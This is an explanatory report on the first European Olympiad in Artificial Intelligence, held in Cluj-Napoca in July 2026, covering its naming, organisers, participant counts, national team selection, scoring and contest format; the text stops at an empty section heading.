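# The first European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, Cluj-Napoca, July 2026

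## Which olympiad Cluj hosted

The European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (EUROAI) is a contest in which high school students build and train AI models. Its first edition ran from 14 to 19 July 2026 at Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. The organisers first announced it as the Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (CEOAI) but had changed the name by the time they published the results. Some press reports called it the international olympiad in AI, but the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a different contest, held in Astana, Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August.

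The mix-up appears in the coverage of one Romanian newspaper, *Cotidianul*. On 13 July, Lupu (2026) previewed the event under its proper name in *Cluj-Napoca devine capitala europeană a Inteligenței Artificiale*. On 15 July, the day of the opening ceremony, Cornea (2026) wrote in *Premieră pentru România. Olimpiada internațională de AI, la Cluj* that Romania was hosting the international AI olympiad for the first time. Later in the article, Cornea also refers to a "Central European International Olympiad (CEOAI)".

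"A first for Romania" was true, because the contest had never been held before. "International" was true in the ordinary sense, since Cornea counted 30 countries at the ceremony, including Puerto Rico and the United Arab Emirates. But two other AI contests have "International" in their official names, and Cluj hosted neither. The president of one of them, John Shawe-Taylor of the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO), was among the guests, according to Agerpres' *Over 200 students from 32 countries participate in Central European Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and his presence may have added to the confusion.

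### What a science olympiad is

A science olympiad is a yearly contest in one subject for secondary school students. Each country runs national rounds, picks a small team from the best finishers and sends it to the host city. A typical example is the Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI), a programming contest that the Cluj organisers took as their model. Its rules allow up to four students per team, with a leader and a deputy, and the teams in Cluj also had four students.

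The team hardly matters once the tasks begin, because each student works alone and gets an individual score, as Cornea notes of the Cluj contest. Medals also go to students, though people add up each country's total afterwards.

Medals are also common. At the IAIO in Ljubljana in February 2026, the organisers awarded 9 gold, 15 silver and 24 bronze medals among 98 contestants, according to IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026). With 48 medals in total, a bronze meant finishing roughly in the top half. A headline that gives a medal count without the number of contestants is therefore hard to interpret.

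### Three AI olympiads

School olympiads in mathematics and programming are decades old, but the worldwide AI olympiads began only in 2024, when two started within a month of each other.

The IOAI came first. According to the regulations of IOAI (2025), the LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered in Bulgaria, founded it in December 2023. The first edition took place in August 2024 in Burgas, on the Bulgarian coast, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. It had a scientific round on machine learning, language processing and computer vision, and a practical round on AI and the arts.

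The IOAI has grown fast. Its 2025 edition in Beijing had 300 students from 61 countries, according to HSE, a Russian university. For 2026, The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) reports more than 500 students from 106 countries, but the Embassy of Serbia in Kazakhstan's *Representatives of the Embassy of the Republic of Serbia Visit the Serbian* (2026) reports 450 students. By either count, it is several times the size of the other two AI olympiads. The IOAI now also runs a team challenge and a separate contest for countries with little olympiad history.

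Astana was a late choice. The 2026 IOAI was originally due to take place at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. On 21 March, the IOAI's chair, Elena Marinova, wrote to the national teams that the organisers and the Abu Dhabi hosts had jointly decided to move it. In the letter (IOAI, 2026), she cited "recent developments in the Middle East". Kazakhstan was chosen for safety, ease of travel, government support, the local team's experience and the chance to keep the August dates. The Kazakh partner had already hosted the international chemistry and biology olympiads.

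The IAIO is smaller. Two research centres under UNESCO's auspices, IRCAI and ICAIRE, organised its first edition in Riyadh in September 2024, and IRCAI (2024) counted 90 students from 25 countries. The Saudi data authority, a co-organiser, announced the winners through PR Newswire in *SDAIA Awards Medals to 44 Students from Over 25 Countries* (2024). In the headline, it called the event the "First International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", using the exact name of the IOAI, which had finished in Burgas four weeks earlier. If the organisers of these contests mix up the names, it is understandable that a reporter in Cluj would too.

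The IAIO's winter edition in Ljubljana ran from 23 to 27 February 2026. According to the University of Bucharest's *Outstanding results for Romania at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO)*, it drew 95 students from 25 countries; IRCAI counted 98 from 24. Contestants answered theoretical questions in mathematics, logic, physics and data science, then wrote programs for sustainability problems on the online platform Zindi. The University of Bucharest, whose staff led the Romanian team, considers it the only international AI olympiad that systematically examines both theory and practice.

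EUROAI is about as large as the IAIO: uoi.ua (2026), the site of a Ukrainian olympiad federation, gives 94 contestants from 24 countries.

| | IOAI | IAIO | EUROAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | Founded December 2023, first held August 2024 | First held September 2024 | Announced 2025, first held July 2026 |
| Organisers | LERAI Foundation, with a different host each year | IRCAI, with ICAIRE in Riyadh and ACM Slovenia in Ljubljana | Babeș-Bolyai University, the Romanian education ministry and the Nitro Association |
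| First and latest editions | Burgas 2024, Astana 2026 | Riyadh 2024, Ljubljana 2026 | Cluj-Napoca 2026 |
| Size of latest edition | 450 to over 500 students, over 100 countries | 95 to 98 students, 24 or 25 countries | 94 contestants, 24 countries |
| What it tests | Practical AI tasks, alone and in a team challenge | Theory, then practical problems, with attention to ethics | Building models, on two practical days |
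| 2027 host | Singapore | Vietnam | |

### Whose rules Cluj followed

Sources link the Cluj contest to both worldwide olympiads, the IOAI and the IAIO. IOAI's *Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an announcement published on the IOAI's site in December 2025, says the contest "follows the IOAI structure, with 2 days of practical challenges" and recommends it as preparation for the IOAI. The Ukrainian federation, in uoi.ua's *European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same event as "held to IAIO standards".

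The Cluj contest's format fits the IOAI's description better than the IAIO's. The IAIO's special feature is its theory round. The university did promise "theoretical and practical tests" in its opening-day release, but Bogdan Miron, a member of the contest's international committee, told Cornea that students write code and produce models for five hours on each of two days.

The people involved had closer ties to the IAIO. Shawe-Taylor came to the opening. The Nitro Association, one of the Cluj organisers, had paid for Romania's team to go to Ljubljana, where IAIO members elected two Romanians to its committees. *Central-Eurpean Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the host faculty at Babeș-Bolyai University, says the practical tasks would follow the structure of "the international AI olympiads", in the plural, and that the platform for selecting Romania's Cluj team would also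 be used to select its IAIO team for 2027. The two descriptions can both be right if "structure" means the timetable and "standards" means something looser. The Ukrainian federation uses the phrase without explaining it.

The IOAI changed how it classified the Cluj contest during the spring. It sorts contests into tiers, with itself at the top, then regional olympiads for whole continents, then subregional ones for groups of neighbouring countries. In February, its *Regional Olympiads in Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) listed CEOAI among the regional olympiads under IOAI supervision. By April, IOAI (2026) had classed it as subregional. In May, IOAI (2026) published a new list without it, but the word "including" introduced that list, so the omission may mean nothing.

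### The informatics model and the new name

CEOI also began in Cluj-Napoca, in 1994, at Romania's initiative, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Team Romania wins one gold, two silver medals at Central European Olympiad*. CEOI's *About the Central-European Olympiad in Informatics* (2024) lists Croatia, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia as regular members, and Ukraine has since joined. Other countries come as guests. Contestants sit two five-hour exams in the format of the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world championship in programming, and several countries send the same team to CEOI for practice.

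The AI contest has the same format as CEOI: four students to a team, two five-hour days, guests from outside the region, and a date shortly before a world contest. The Ukrainian federation calls it CEOI's "younger sister". The organisers drew the parallel themselves and clearly hope the contest will develop in a similar way. At the opening, Miron told the students that they were founders of the event, not its guests, and that people would one day look back at that hall as the place where it started.

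The first EUROAI, with 94 contestants from 24 countries in Cluj, was larger than its older sister contest, CEOI. According to uoi.ua's *Central European Olympiad 2026* (2026), CEOI's 2026 edition, held in Ljubljana the week before, had 59 contestants from 15 countries. In a press release dated 20 July, Agerpres' *Comunicat de presă* (2026), the organisers said they had renamed CEOAI to EUROAI because of the considerable interest from high school students all over Europe.

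The reason is believable, but the organisers wanted a Europe-wide contest before they had the turnout for one. The December announcement already mentioned students "from across Europe" when nine countries had signed up, and the host faculty had promised to put Romania on the map of "continental-level" AI competitions. The name "Central European" fit the model for the contest better than its intended reach.

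The old name stayed in use for a while. The news agency Agerpres carried the release on 24 July, and *Romania wins one gold, seven silver medals at first Central European Olympiad* (Dumitrescu, 2026), published the same day, still used the old name. By November the Romanian press was using the new name, as in *În loc să ne temem de AI, mai bine să găsim modalități* (Mărăcine, 2026).

The new name is also easy to confuse with the European Olympiad in AI (EOAI), a regional contest planned by the IOAI. In April 2026 the IOAI named Serbia as the EOAI host for 2027. It counts the Serbian event as the first edition, so the Cluj olympiad was not an EOAI. A student who lists a "European AI olympiad" on a university application in 2028 will have to name the city to make clear which contest it was.

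### How a model learns and how judges score it

EUROAI differs from CEOI most in the marking. In a programming olympiad, the judges run a contestant's program and check whether its answers are correct and how efficiently it produces them. In an AI task, the contestant trains a model to make predictions, and the score depends on how good they are overall. Even the winner's model will get some wrong. Telling edible sweet chestnuts from horse chestnuts, which look similar but are poisonous, is an everyday task that can explain the terms.

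A *model* is a program that uses many adjustable values to turn an input into an answer. Here the input is a photograph and the answer is "sweet" or "horse". Nobody writes rules about pointed tips or spiky husks into the program. The values start out more or less random, so the first answers are no better than guesses.

*Training* sets those values. Suppose the organisers hand out 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. The computer runs a few through the model, compares the answers with the labels, and shifts each value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next few, going through the whole set many times. These photographs are the *training data*.

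Miron summed up the contest for Cornea by saying that the students do not use ChatGPT, they create it. This describes the principle fairly, since language models also learn by repeated small corrections. But the students work on a much smaller scale. In five hours, a student can train a model for one narrow job, such as the chestnut task.

A model with enough adjustable values can memorise its training photographs and still be useless on new ones, which is called overfitting. To check for this, a careful contestant trains the model on, say, 800 of the photographs and keeps 200 aside as *validation data*. If the model gets 99% of the 800 right but only 75% of the 200, it has mostly memorised its training photographs.

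The organisers keep a further set of, say, 500 photographs whose labels the contestants never see. They use this *hidden test data* to calculate the official score. The validation score would be unsuitable even if every contestant were honest, because someone who tries thirty versions of a model and keeps the one that did best on the 200 photographs has selected partly for skill and partly for luck, and the luck will not carry over to new photographs.

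A *metric* is the formula that turns the model's answers on the test data into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of answers. A model that gets 430 of the 500 right has an accuracy of 0.86.

The choice of metric can change who wins. If 450 of the 500 test photographs show sweet chestnuts and 50 show horse chestnuts, a model that always answers "sweet" has an accuracy of 0.90. It beats the model above, even though it labels all 50 poisonous nuts as edible. A different metric calculates the share of correct answers for each kind of chestnut and averages the two. The model that always answers "sweet" gets 1.00 on sweet chestnuts and 0 on horse chestnuts, so it scores 0.50. If the other model's 430 correct answers were 385 sweet and 45 horse chestnuts, its shares are about 0.86 and 0.90, and it scores 0.88.

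## How the university and its partners ran the event

On 22 December 2025, the IOAI published an invitation to the contest. Interested countries had to apply for accreditation through a form on the contest's website, preferably early so that the host could arrange accommodation. Nine countries were already accredited when the invitation came out.

European teams could come to Cluj as full participants, and teams from outside Europe could come as guests. Students could also take part unofficially online. Accredited countries could use the contest's platform to train their students or run their own selection. According to Fodor (2025), in *Romania’s Cluj to host first edition of Central European Olympiad*, the organisers adapted their rules from older science olympiads and let each country's representatives pick a delegation through an established contest or another accredited process. A country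 without its own AI olympiad could therefore still send a team.

In its notice, the host faculty at Babeș-Bolyai University announced the contest for 13 to 18 July, but the IOAI's invitation gave 14 to 19 July, which became the final dates. Lupu's press report of 13 July, which relied on a university press release, still gave the faculty's dates two days before the opening. This suggests that parts of the release were out of date by then. Lupu's figure of 21 participating countries may also be outdated.

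### Who did what

The university's Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science hosted the event. The Ministry of Education and the Cluj County School Inspectorate, which oversees the county's schools, gave it official backing, according to Lupu, who does not say what their support consisted of. The ministry sent a speaker to the opening and, as Dumitrescu reported, announced Romania's medals afterwards.

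Contestants used the Nitro Association's platform, Nitro AI Judge, and Romania selected its team on a Nitro site. Babeș-Bolyai University's *Programme* (2026) for the opening ceremony lists no speaker under the association's name. Bogdan Miron spoke for the international committee.

Two companies also had speakers. Mihai Nadăș represented Computacenter, an IT services company, and Renee Ryan represented Marsh, an insurance broker and risk adviser. The university listed both companies as "collaborators", which could mean anything from providing substantial funding to giving a talk for the students.

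### Who paid

Neither the IOAI in its December invitation nor the faculty in its notice said who would pay for the teams' travel, rooms and meals. The accreditation form shows that the host meant to organise the rooms, but not that it would pay for them.

Under CEOI rules, teams pay only for the journey to and from the host city, and the organisers cover all local expenses. Observers and accompanying persons pay for their own stay. The Cluj organisers may well have adopted these rules too, but this is a guess based on how much else they took from CEOI.

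The only identified funder is Citadel, presumably the American investment firm. It sponsored the Ukrainian team's trip, which the Ukrainian Federation of Olympiad Programming organised, according to uoi.ua's *Європейська ШІ 2026* (2026). This would fit the CEOI rule that visiting teams must find the money for their own travel, but the federation does not specify which costs Citadel covered. Who paid for the other delegations is unknown, and so is the total cost of the event.

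### The opening ceremony

The ceremony took place on Wednesday 15 July in the Auditorium Maximum, in one of the university's central buildings. It began with the Romanian anthem. Cornea writes that the audience was about to sit down when, to its surprise, the European anthem started to play.

Babeș-Bolyai University had planned a two-hour programme with eleven speakers. Five of them represented the state or the city: a presidential adviser, a ministry official, the prefect (the government's representative in the county), the mayor and someone from the school inspectorate. Ten minutes were set aside to tell the contestants about the tasks and the schedule. The longest item was the parade, with 40 minutes for 32 delegations to come forward one by one with their flags.

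Rector Daniel David spoke first and presented the olympiad as part of the university's wider work on AI. He said that Babeș-Bolyai had proposed Romania's first bachelor's programme in the field and that, as a government minister, he had supported teaching AI in schools and universities. He said hosting the contest would help train specialists for what he called a strategic field, and added that AI must be developed responsibly and with respect for clear ethical principles.

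The remark on ethics was arguably the most useful part of the message for students about to spend two days building models. The university gave it half a sentence in its press release, after a long quotation about the university's achievements. David may have said more in the hall, but the release does not specify which principles he meant or how a contestant might apply them. Agerpres carried the release in Romanian but left the remark out of its English version.

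Miron's speech was about the students. He flattered them by calling them the founders of the event, but he also had a point, because they had no earlier EUROAI tasks to practise on and nobody could tell them how a medal from Cluj would be valued.

Cornea reports that Miron also had a broader argument for holding the contest. Miron thinks young people should shape how AI changes happen and affect their lives, rather than merely watch. A modelling contest obviously helps with training specialists, which David had talked about, but its contribution to Miron's more ambitious goal is less certain. A student who can train a good model in five hours understands the technology better than most adults, but decisions about its use also depend on laws, money and employers.

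After the ceremony, the event moved to the edge of the city. Cornea wrote that the contestants would work in the computer laboratories of the Regional Centre for Creative Industries (CREIC). The two contest days were probably 16 and 17 July, since uoi.ua's report on the Ukrainian medals is dated 18 July, the day for which Lupu had announced the closing gala.

### How many students came

Published counts of the students range from 90 to over 200. The university gave the highest figure in its opening-day release. Cornea, reporting from the ceremony the same day, gave half that. The lowest is from RKB's *Prvý ročník Európskej olympiády v AI (EUROAI)*, a short item that a reader sent to the Czech IT news site Root.cz.

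| Source | Students | Countries | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupu, 13 July | not given | 21 | Countries expected |
| Agerpres, 15 July (university release) | over 200 | 32 | Students "participating" |
| Cornea, 15 July | over 100 | 30 | Students at the opening |
| uoi.ua, 18 July | 94 | 24 | Contestants |
| Dumitrescu, 24 July (ministry) | more than 90 | over 20 in Europe, plus invited delegations | Contestants |
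| RKB, undated | 90 | more than 20 | Contestants, some of them only online |

The university's figure of over 200 high school students is hard to reconcile with the size of the teams. At four students each, 32 teams make 128 students. Romania had more than four contestants, since it won eight medals, but a few extra Romanians do not explain a difference of more than 70. RKB mentions two leaders per delegation, but including them brings the total to only 192, and the university was counting only students.

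The Ukrainian federation's count of 94 competitors is the best figure because it is exact and matches the federation's note that the winner finished ahead of 93 others. The rounder numbers from the ministry and RKB are consistent with it.

It is still unclear how many students competed in the laboratories in Cluj. If the 94 includes the online contestants whom RKB mentions, fewer than 94 were there in person. The number of countries is also unclear. The ministry counted European countries and invited delegations separately, while the federation gave a single total without saying whether it included guests or online teams.

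### What the organisers promised and what took place

In its notice, the faculty at Babeș-Bolyai University advertised practical challenges, "thematic sections" on AI in health, the environment, education and ethics, and workshops and panels with researchers, professors and companies. On the opening day, the university also mentioned mentoring sessions and described the tests as both theoretical and practical.

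The practical challenges certainly took place. RKB describes three tasks in five hours on each of the two contest days. There was probably no separate theory test, since neither RKB nor the faculty's notice mentions one. The faculty promised only a week "blending theoretical knowledge with practical, real-world applications", a phrase the IOAI also used in December. Whoever wrote the opening-day release may have taken that phrase to mean there was a theory exam.

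The thematic sections are more doubtful. Dumitrescu, citing the ministry, lists the fields from which the problems came:

- model interpretability, which means working out how a model arrives at its answers
- optical character recognition, or reading text from images
- mathematical and physical modelling
- computer vision
- the security of machine learning

The ministry's list consists of technical fields and includes none of the four advertised themes. The tasks could still have used data related to those themes, though the list does not show whether they did. For example, a computer vision task can use X-rays, and Cornea had written on the opening day that students would build models to assess the possibility of cancer from an X-ray.

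Ethics is the theme with the least evidence behind it. Lupu had announced debates on the social effects of automation, but neither uoi.ua nor RKB mentions any. Interpretability and security come closest to ethics, because both affect whether people can trust a model. However, a contestant can solve a task on either subject with technical skill alone, without asking whether anyone should use the model.

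The workshops, talks and company meetings may well have gone ahead. The six-day event had only two five-hour contest days, which left plenty of time for them, and both companies were on the programme for the opening. The Ukrainian federation and RKB do not mention these activities, but both wrote mainly about results.

### The board and the next hosts

During the week in Cluj, two Ukrainians, Melisa Galiba and Anton Tsypko, were elected to the olympiad's board, according to uoi.ua. Galiba was one of the Ukrainian team's two leaders. The Serbian teacher Miloš Arsić won a seat that week on the international committee that organises the olympiad, according to *PROFESOR MILOŠ ARSIĆ IZABRAN ZA ČLANA MEĐUNARODNOG KOMITETA* (Milenković, 2026). The board and the committee could be the same body.

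The contest will move from Romania to Serbia in 2027 and Czechia in 2028, according to RKB. CEOI has also moved between countries, and its 26th edition was in Bratislava, according to Stiripesurse.ro.

Serbia's role is unclear, however, because the IOAI's own European olympiad, the EOAI, is also due there in 2027. Serbia may host the two contests separately, they may share an event, or RKB may have confused them. Arsić's seat on the committee makes a Serbian EUROAI more plausible but does not rule out a mistake. The IOAI has announced no European olympiad in Czechia, so the same confusion would not explain why RKB lists that country for 2028, but RKB's short item is again the only evidence.

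## How a country chooses and prepares its team

### Who could enter

According to RKB, a country needed accreditation and a delegation of four contestants and two leaders to compete in Cluj as a full participant rather than as a guest or online.

The invitation was for high school students and gave no age limit. The actual limit was probably close to that in the IOAI (2025) regulations, which admit anyone who is 20 or younger on 1 July and was still in full-time school on or after 1 December of the previous year. Another possible model is CEOI's *Regulations*, which set no age limit of their own and admit anyone eligible for that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOAI's December date lets students compete in the summer after they leave school. EUROAI evidently allowed this too, because uoi.ua describes one of the four Ukrainians, Roman Mielamud, as a graduate of a Kyiv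 lyceum.

The older contests require a country to hold a selection rather than just name four talented students. IOI requires the selection to test ability and be open to every eligible student. IOAI asks for a country-wide competition in AI, informatics, mathematics, linguistics or a related field, and forbids organisers to profit from students' fees. EUROAI's condition seems looser, since it also accepted an accredited process other than a contest.

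When two organisations in one country both want to send the team, the IOAI's board urges them to agree and picks one if they cannot. For regional and subregional contests, IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in AI* gives priority to the organisation that holds the country's IOAI accreditation. Another organisation may fill the place only until an IOAI-accredited one exists. EUROAI had only loose ties to the IOAI by the summer, so this policy may not have applied in Cluj. Romania, the host country, did have two separate organisers.

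### Romania's two contests

Romania's 2025 national AI olympiad has two names in IOAI's *Romania’s National AI Olympiad (ROAI 2025) Kicks Off with Government-Backed Edition* (2025): ROAI (Romanian Olympiad in AI) in the headline and ONIA (Olimpiada Națională de Inteligență Artificială) in the text. More than 400 students took the county round on 29 April, and the best 150 went on to a five-hour final at the University of Bucharest in May. In June, a week-long camp with three more five-hour exams decided which eight students would go to the IOAI in Beijing.

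Romania also used the 2025 contest to choose a second team, the four students who went to the IAIO in February 2026. None of them had been in Beijing. They qualified through the Bucharest final and a last selection round at Politehnica, a technical university in the same city, according to Tribuna Învățământului's *Elevii români, medaliați la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială de Iarnă*.

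By 2026 ROAI and ONIA were separate contests. Romania selected its teams for Cluj and the next IAIO through ROAI, and its team for the IOAI through ONIA. ONIA's national stage took place at Politehnica from 17 to 20 April. Its organisers included the Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence (HRIA), a national research project. HRIA's director, Adina Florea, also headed ONIA's scientific committee.

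The education ministry's role is clearest in ONIA, which it supports and where it awards the official medals, with a separate ranking for each school grade. ROAI selected Romania's team for EUROAI. Agerpres lists ROAI's partners as two Bucharest schools, the Nitro Association and the universities of Bucharest, Cluj and Iași, but not the ministry. The ministry did co-organise EUROAI, however, and later decided that Romania's team would take part as a guest delegation.

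It is unclear why the contests separated. "Olympiad" is an official category in Romanian schools, defined in the Romanian Ministry of Education and Research's *Normele metodologice privind organizarea și desfășurarea olimpiadelor școlare și a concursurilor școlare* (2025) as a competition of excellence based on one or more subjects. A proposed syllabus from about the same time, *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), is an annex to the rules for a single AI olympiad. It has the same four stages as ROAI and directs students to Nitro's platform to practise, so the people behind ROAI may still have expected, in late 2025, to run the official contest. Plans for the national phase also changed. Fodor had reported that it would take place in Timișoara in April, but neither contest held its national stage there.

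### How the Romanian team got to Cluj

ROAI's local stage ran from 31 January to 15 February and drew 534 registrations, according to the University of Bucharest. A county stage followed, then a national stage at Genesis College in Bucharest and a training camp at Tudor Vianu, a Bucharest high school for computer science. The 534 is hard to compare with the previous year's figure of 400, because people who register may not sit the exam.

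If ROAI used the proposed syllabus, contestants needed only Python, basic data cleaning, search algorithms and simple models such as decision trees for the local stage. The county stage added text and image processing. The national stage added neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple calculations. Students in the two oldest grades also had to know reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The step from county to national level was probably the hardest, because neural networks take much longer to learn than the earlier topics.

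Much of the preparation was free. Students could practise on Nitro AI Judge all year and watch recorded lessons from earlier training camps. In 2025, former IOAI contestants made introductory videos, doctoral students ran workshops at the final, and professors taught more advanced topics at the camp, such as adapting an existing language model to a new task.

Romania sent eight students to Cluj, enough for two teams. The Central European Olympiad in Informatics allows its host country a second team, and the Cluj organisers may have copied that rule. Six of the eight students attended schools with "informatics" in their names. Two of those schools, one in Bucharest and one in the smaller city of Râmnicu Vâlcea, had two students each.

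In its passage on ROAI, Agerpres thanks four supporters, ReaktorX, Bucharest Cram School, Algolymp and the trading firm Jane Street, but doesn't say what they gave. Jane Street and the Ukrainian team's sponsor, Citadel, both rely on people who can build predictive models, which probably explains their interest in these students.

### How other countries do it

Most national AI contests in Europe were set up to choose a team for the IOAI, and countries could use the same contests to find students for Cluj. The contests usually start online and end with a supervised round in person.

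| Contest | First stage | Later stages | Selects for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAI, Romania | Local round | County round, national round, training camp | EUROAI and IAIO |
| ONIA, Romania | County round | National round, team selection | IOAI |
| Poland | Remote round | Two-day regional rounds in four cities | IOAI |
| Greece | Three months online | Final in Athens | IOAI |
| Portugal | Three online phases | Final in Lisbon | IOAI |
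| Moldova | Team registration and mentoring | Project, then presentation to a jury | An international AI olympiad |

In Poland, four universities run the contest together. According to the University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* (2026), 138 students took part in the regional rounds in March 2026, working on AI tasks from nine to four on both days of a weekend. The organisers want the contest to become as important as the country's mathematics and informatics olympiads.

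Greece has a research centre in charge, with two professional societies and an education policy institute as partners. Entry is free, and the top four go to the IOAI. According to the Athena Research Center's *2nd Greek Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisers also pay for the team's travel and accommodation. This is a valuable promise, because the IOAI leaves the cost of getting there to the participants. Portugal's contest is free too, as ONIA's *Official Regulation* states, and teachers register whole classes for it. That probably reaches students who would never have looked for an AI contest themselves. (Portugal and Moldova both call their contests ONIA, like Romania.)

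Moldova has no exam. According to Moldova Live's *Moldova is organizing, for the first time, the National Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*, teams work with mentors from January to May, then submit a project and present it to a jury of experts. This is good training for a career in the field but an odd way to pick people for a contest like EUROAI, because a jury that sees a finished team project cannot easily tell who did the work or whether that person could do it alone in five hours.

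JetBrains' *Cyprus IOAI Team Training* invites students who live in Cyprus to train for the country's team with the company, which makes programming tools.

### Programming champions or AI specialists

The easiest way to find four contestants is to ask whoever runs the national informatics or mathematics olympiad. Organizers have had decades to improve those contests, and the winners can already write code under time pressure. For a country new to AI competitions, this may be the only realistic option.

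However, a good programmer can have the wrong habits for this kind of contest. Programmers can stop once a program passes every test, but a model can always be better, so the student has to keep deciding what to try next. IOAI quotes Ștefan Asandei, who won a gold medal in Romania's 2025 final and was later in the Cluj team, as saying that the AI olympiad "pushes us to model real-world data, not just write algorithms".

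In practice the two groups overlap. Six of Romania's eight students came from informatics schools, even though they had qualified through an AI contest. These schools may teach the right skills, or their students may be more likely to hear about the contest and to have a teacher who can help. If the second explanation is right, organisers will not find much new talent through an AI contest alone and also need to reach other schools.

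### Theory or practice

A written test is cheap, needs no special computers, and shows whether students understand why a method works or have only learned to copy code. IOAI recommends starting with online multiple-choice questions and moving to practical work later. The first test it recommends assumes no knowledge of AI, and it suggests letting more than 60% of students through, because the aim at that point is to get them interested.

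EUROAI consisted of practical tasks, while the IAIO also has a theory round, and ROAI had to select teams for both. Practice should therefore count for more at the end of selection for the Cluj team. A single combined ranking is poorly suited to choosing both teams, because a student who is excellent at theory but builds average models could easily end up in Cluj when they belong in the IAIO team. ROAI could avoid this by marking theory and practice separately and weighting them differently for each team.

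Results in practical exams depend partly on luck, because a promising idea may suit one dataset and fail on the next. Averaging several exams reduces this effect. If luck affects each exam equally and independently, its effect on the average of three is about 42% smaller than on a single exam (a factor of √3). The 2025 camp was therefore a much fairer way to choose eight students than the one-day final would have been.

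The proposed Romanian syllabus gives students unrestricted internet access in the local stage, and current AI models can write working solutions to tasks at that level. A high score in an online round may therefore be weak evidence of a student's ability. This does limited harm if most entrants go through anyway, but when the cut-off is strict, honest students can lose their places to those who cheat. Even if supervised later rounds remove the cheats, the students who lost their places stay out.

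The selection date also affects how long a team can train. Romania chose its team from the previous year's contest, so it had more time than North Macedonia, which scheduled its IAIO selection in Skopje for 1 February 2026, 22 days before the contest in Ljubljana began. *Macedonian IAIO*, the preparation guide that gives the selection date, recommends an old IAIO theory paper as the main practice material.

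### The same students or different ones

The simplest way for a country to strengthen its team is to send the same students to every contest. EUROAI ended two weeks before the IOAI began, so students who went to both had ten hours of recent contest practice. But EUROAI, held in mid-July, came too late to help much in choosing the IOAI team. The IOAI strongly encourages countries to settle their teams at least two months ahead, which in 2026 meant by early June.

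Sending different students spreads the experience, and the younger ones can return the following year. Romania has mostly done this, filling 20 places in Beijing, Ljubljana and Cluj with at least 18 different students. Asandei went to both Beijing and Cluj. Tudor Morariu seems to have done so too, since his name is on both lists, though with different schools. The Beijing list is in the University of Bucharest's *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*. Romania also had eight students at the 2026 IOAI, according to *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (Dumitrescu, 2026).

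If a country uses one team, a student who has a bad day at the selection camp misses a year of international contests. Two separate national contests give that student a second chance, but the strongest students may have to prepare for both in the same school year or guess which one suits them. The organisers also have to find two sets of tasks, venues and sponsors. Different teams seem the better choice for a large country with many good candidates, but a small country may struggle to find even four candidates.

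### Computers and coaches

Access to computing power matters most in the later stages. An ordinary laptop can train a decision tree in seconds, but a large neural network may take hours without a graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations at once. A student with a good graphics processor can try thirty ideas in the time another student needs for three. Giving everyone the same machine on exam day removes only part of this advantage, because the first student has already learned from months of quicker experiments. To remove the rest, organisers would also have to lend students computing time during preparation.

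Good coaches may be even scarcer. uoi.ua lists Valentyn Melnyk as a coach of all four Ukrainian students in Cluj, three of whom came from Kyiv schools. They may have been the country's best students, but a talented teenager elsewhere would have had little chance of finding a similar teacher. Lorena Danțoș, a silver medallist in Romania's 2025 final, complained that "reliable resources are hard to find" because AI is such a new school subject. Free videos help, but a coach can also look at a student's model and explain why it fails.

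IOAI cites two studies to support its optimism about inequality between countries. A 2020 study by Ali Sharifi found that richer countries take part in the IOI more often but do not rank higher, and a 2024 study by Victor Lilov found a similar result on rankings for the chemistry olympiad. But countries that cannot afford to come have no ranking, so these rankings leave out those most hurt by a lack of money. Programming contests also need much less computing power than training neural networks, so the IOI result may not hold for AI olympiads.

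## The two contest days and how a task is solved

Contestants had five hours to solve three tasks on each of the two contest days. Each task was worth 100 points, according to RKB, so the maximum total was 600. The organisers evidently took this timetable from CEOI, which also sets three tasks in each five-hour round.

### A contest day

With three tasks in five hours, contestants had an average of 100 minutes per task, including time spent reading the statement and waiting for the computer. At the 2025 IOAI, contestants had six hours a day for two or three tasks. A student in Cluj therefore had time for fewer failed experiments.

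The tasks were also new to all contestants, who started from "completely new datasets and requirements", Dumitrescu writes. The IOAI's first day is more predictable because teams get problems to work on at home beforehand, and in 2025 the first day's tasks built on them. The home round for the 2026 IOAI in Astana ran from 1 to 15 July, according to IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), so students who went to both contests had their IOAI deadline on the day of the opening ceremony in Cluj.

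Each contestant works alone at a computer and opens the tasks on Nitro AI Judge. A task consists of a statement explaining the problem and the metric, and a set of data. In the standard type, the student gets training examples with the right answers and test examples without them. Romania's county round in April 2025 used tasks of this type on Nitro, according to *awesome ioai tasks*, an unofficial list of problems from AI olympiads. The student writes a program, usually in Python, trains a model on the training examples and uploads its predictions for the test examples. Organisers can also ask for the code or the trained model. The contest rules of IOAI (2025) for Beijing left this to be decided for each task.

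Nitro then tests the upload and returns a score. Agerpres describes this testing as real-time, so a student can change something, upload again and see whether it helped. But the score is so easy to get that students start to rely on it too much.

IOAI reported that the organisers of Romania's 2025 national olympiad calibrated every Nitro task so that a perfect 100 was attainable. The platform also had a live leaderboard, and students could send questions privately, though everyone saw any answers the organisers gave. The Cluj contest used the same platform a year later, so it probably had most of these features.

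In Beijing, the IOAI hid the ranking from contestants but showed them a simple baseline solution's score and the best score so far on each task. This seems a good compromise, though how much contestants should see of each other's scores is a matter of taste. A full ranking would mostly make them more nervous. A student stuck at 81% who sees that someone has reached 90% knows that more work could raise their score, and a student who already has the best score can move on to another task.

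### Internet, computers and chatbots

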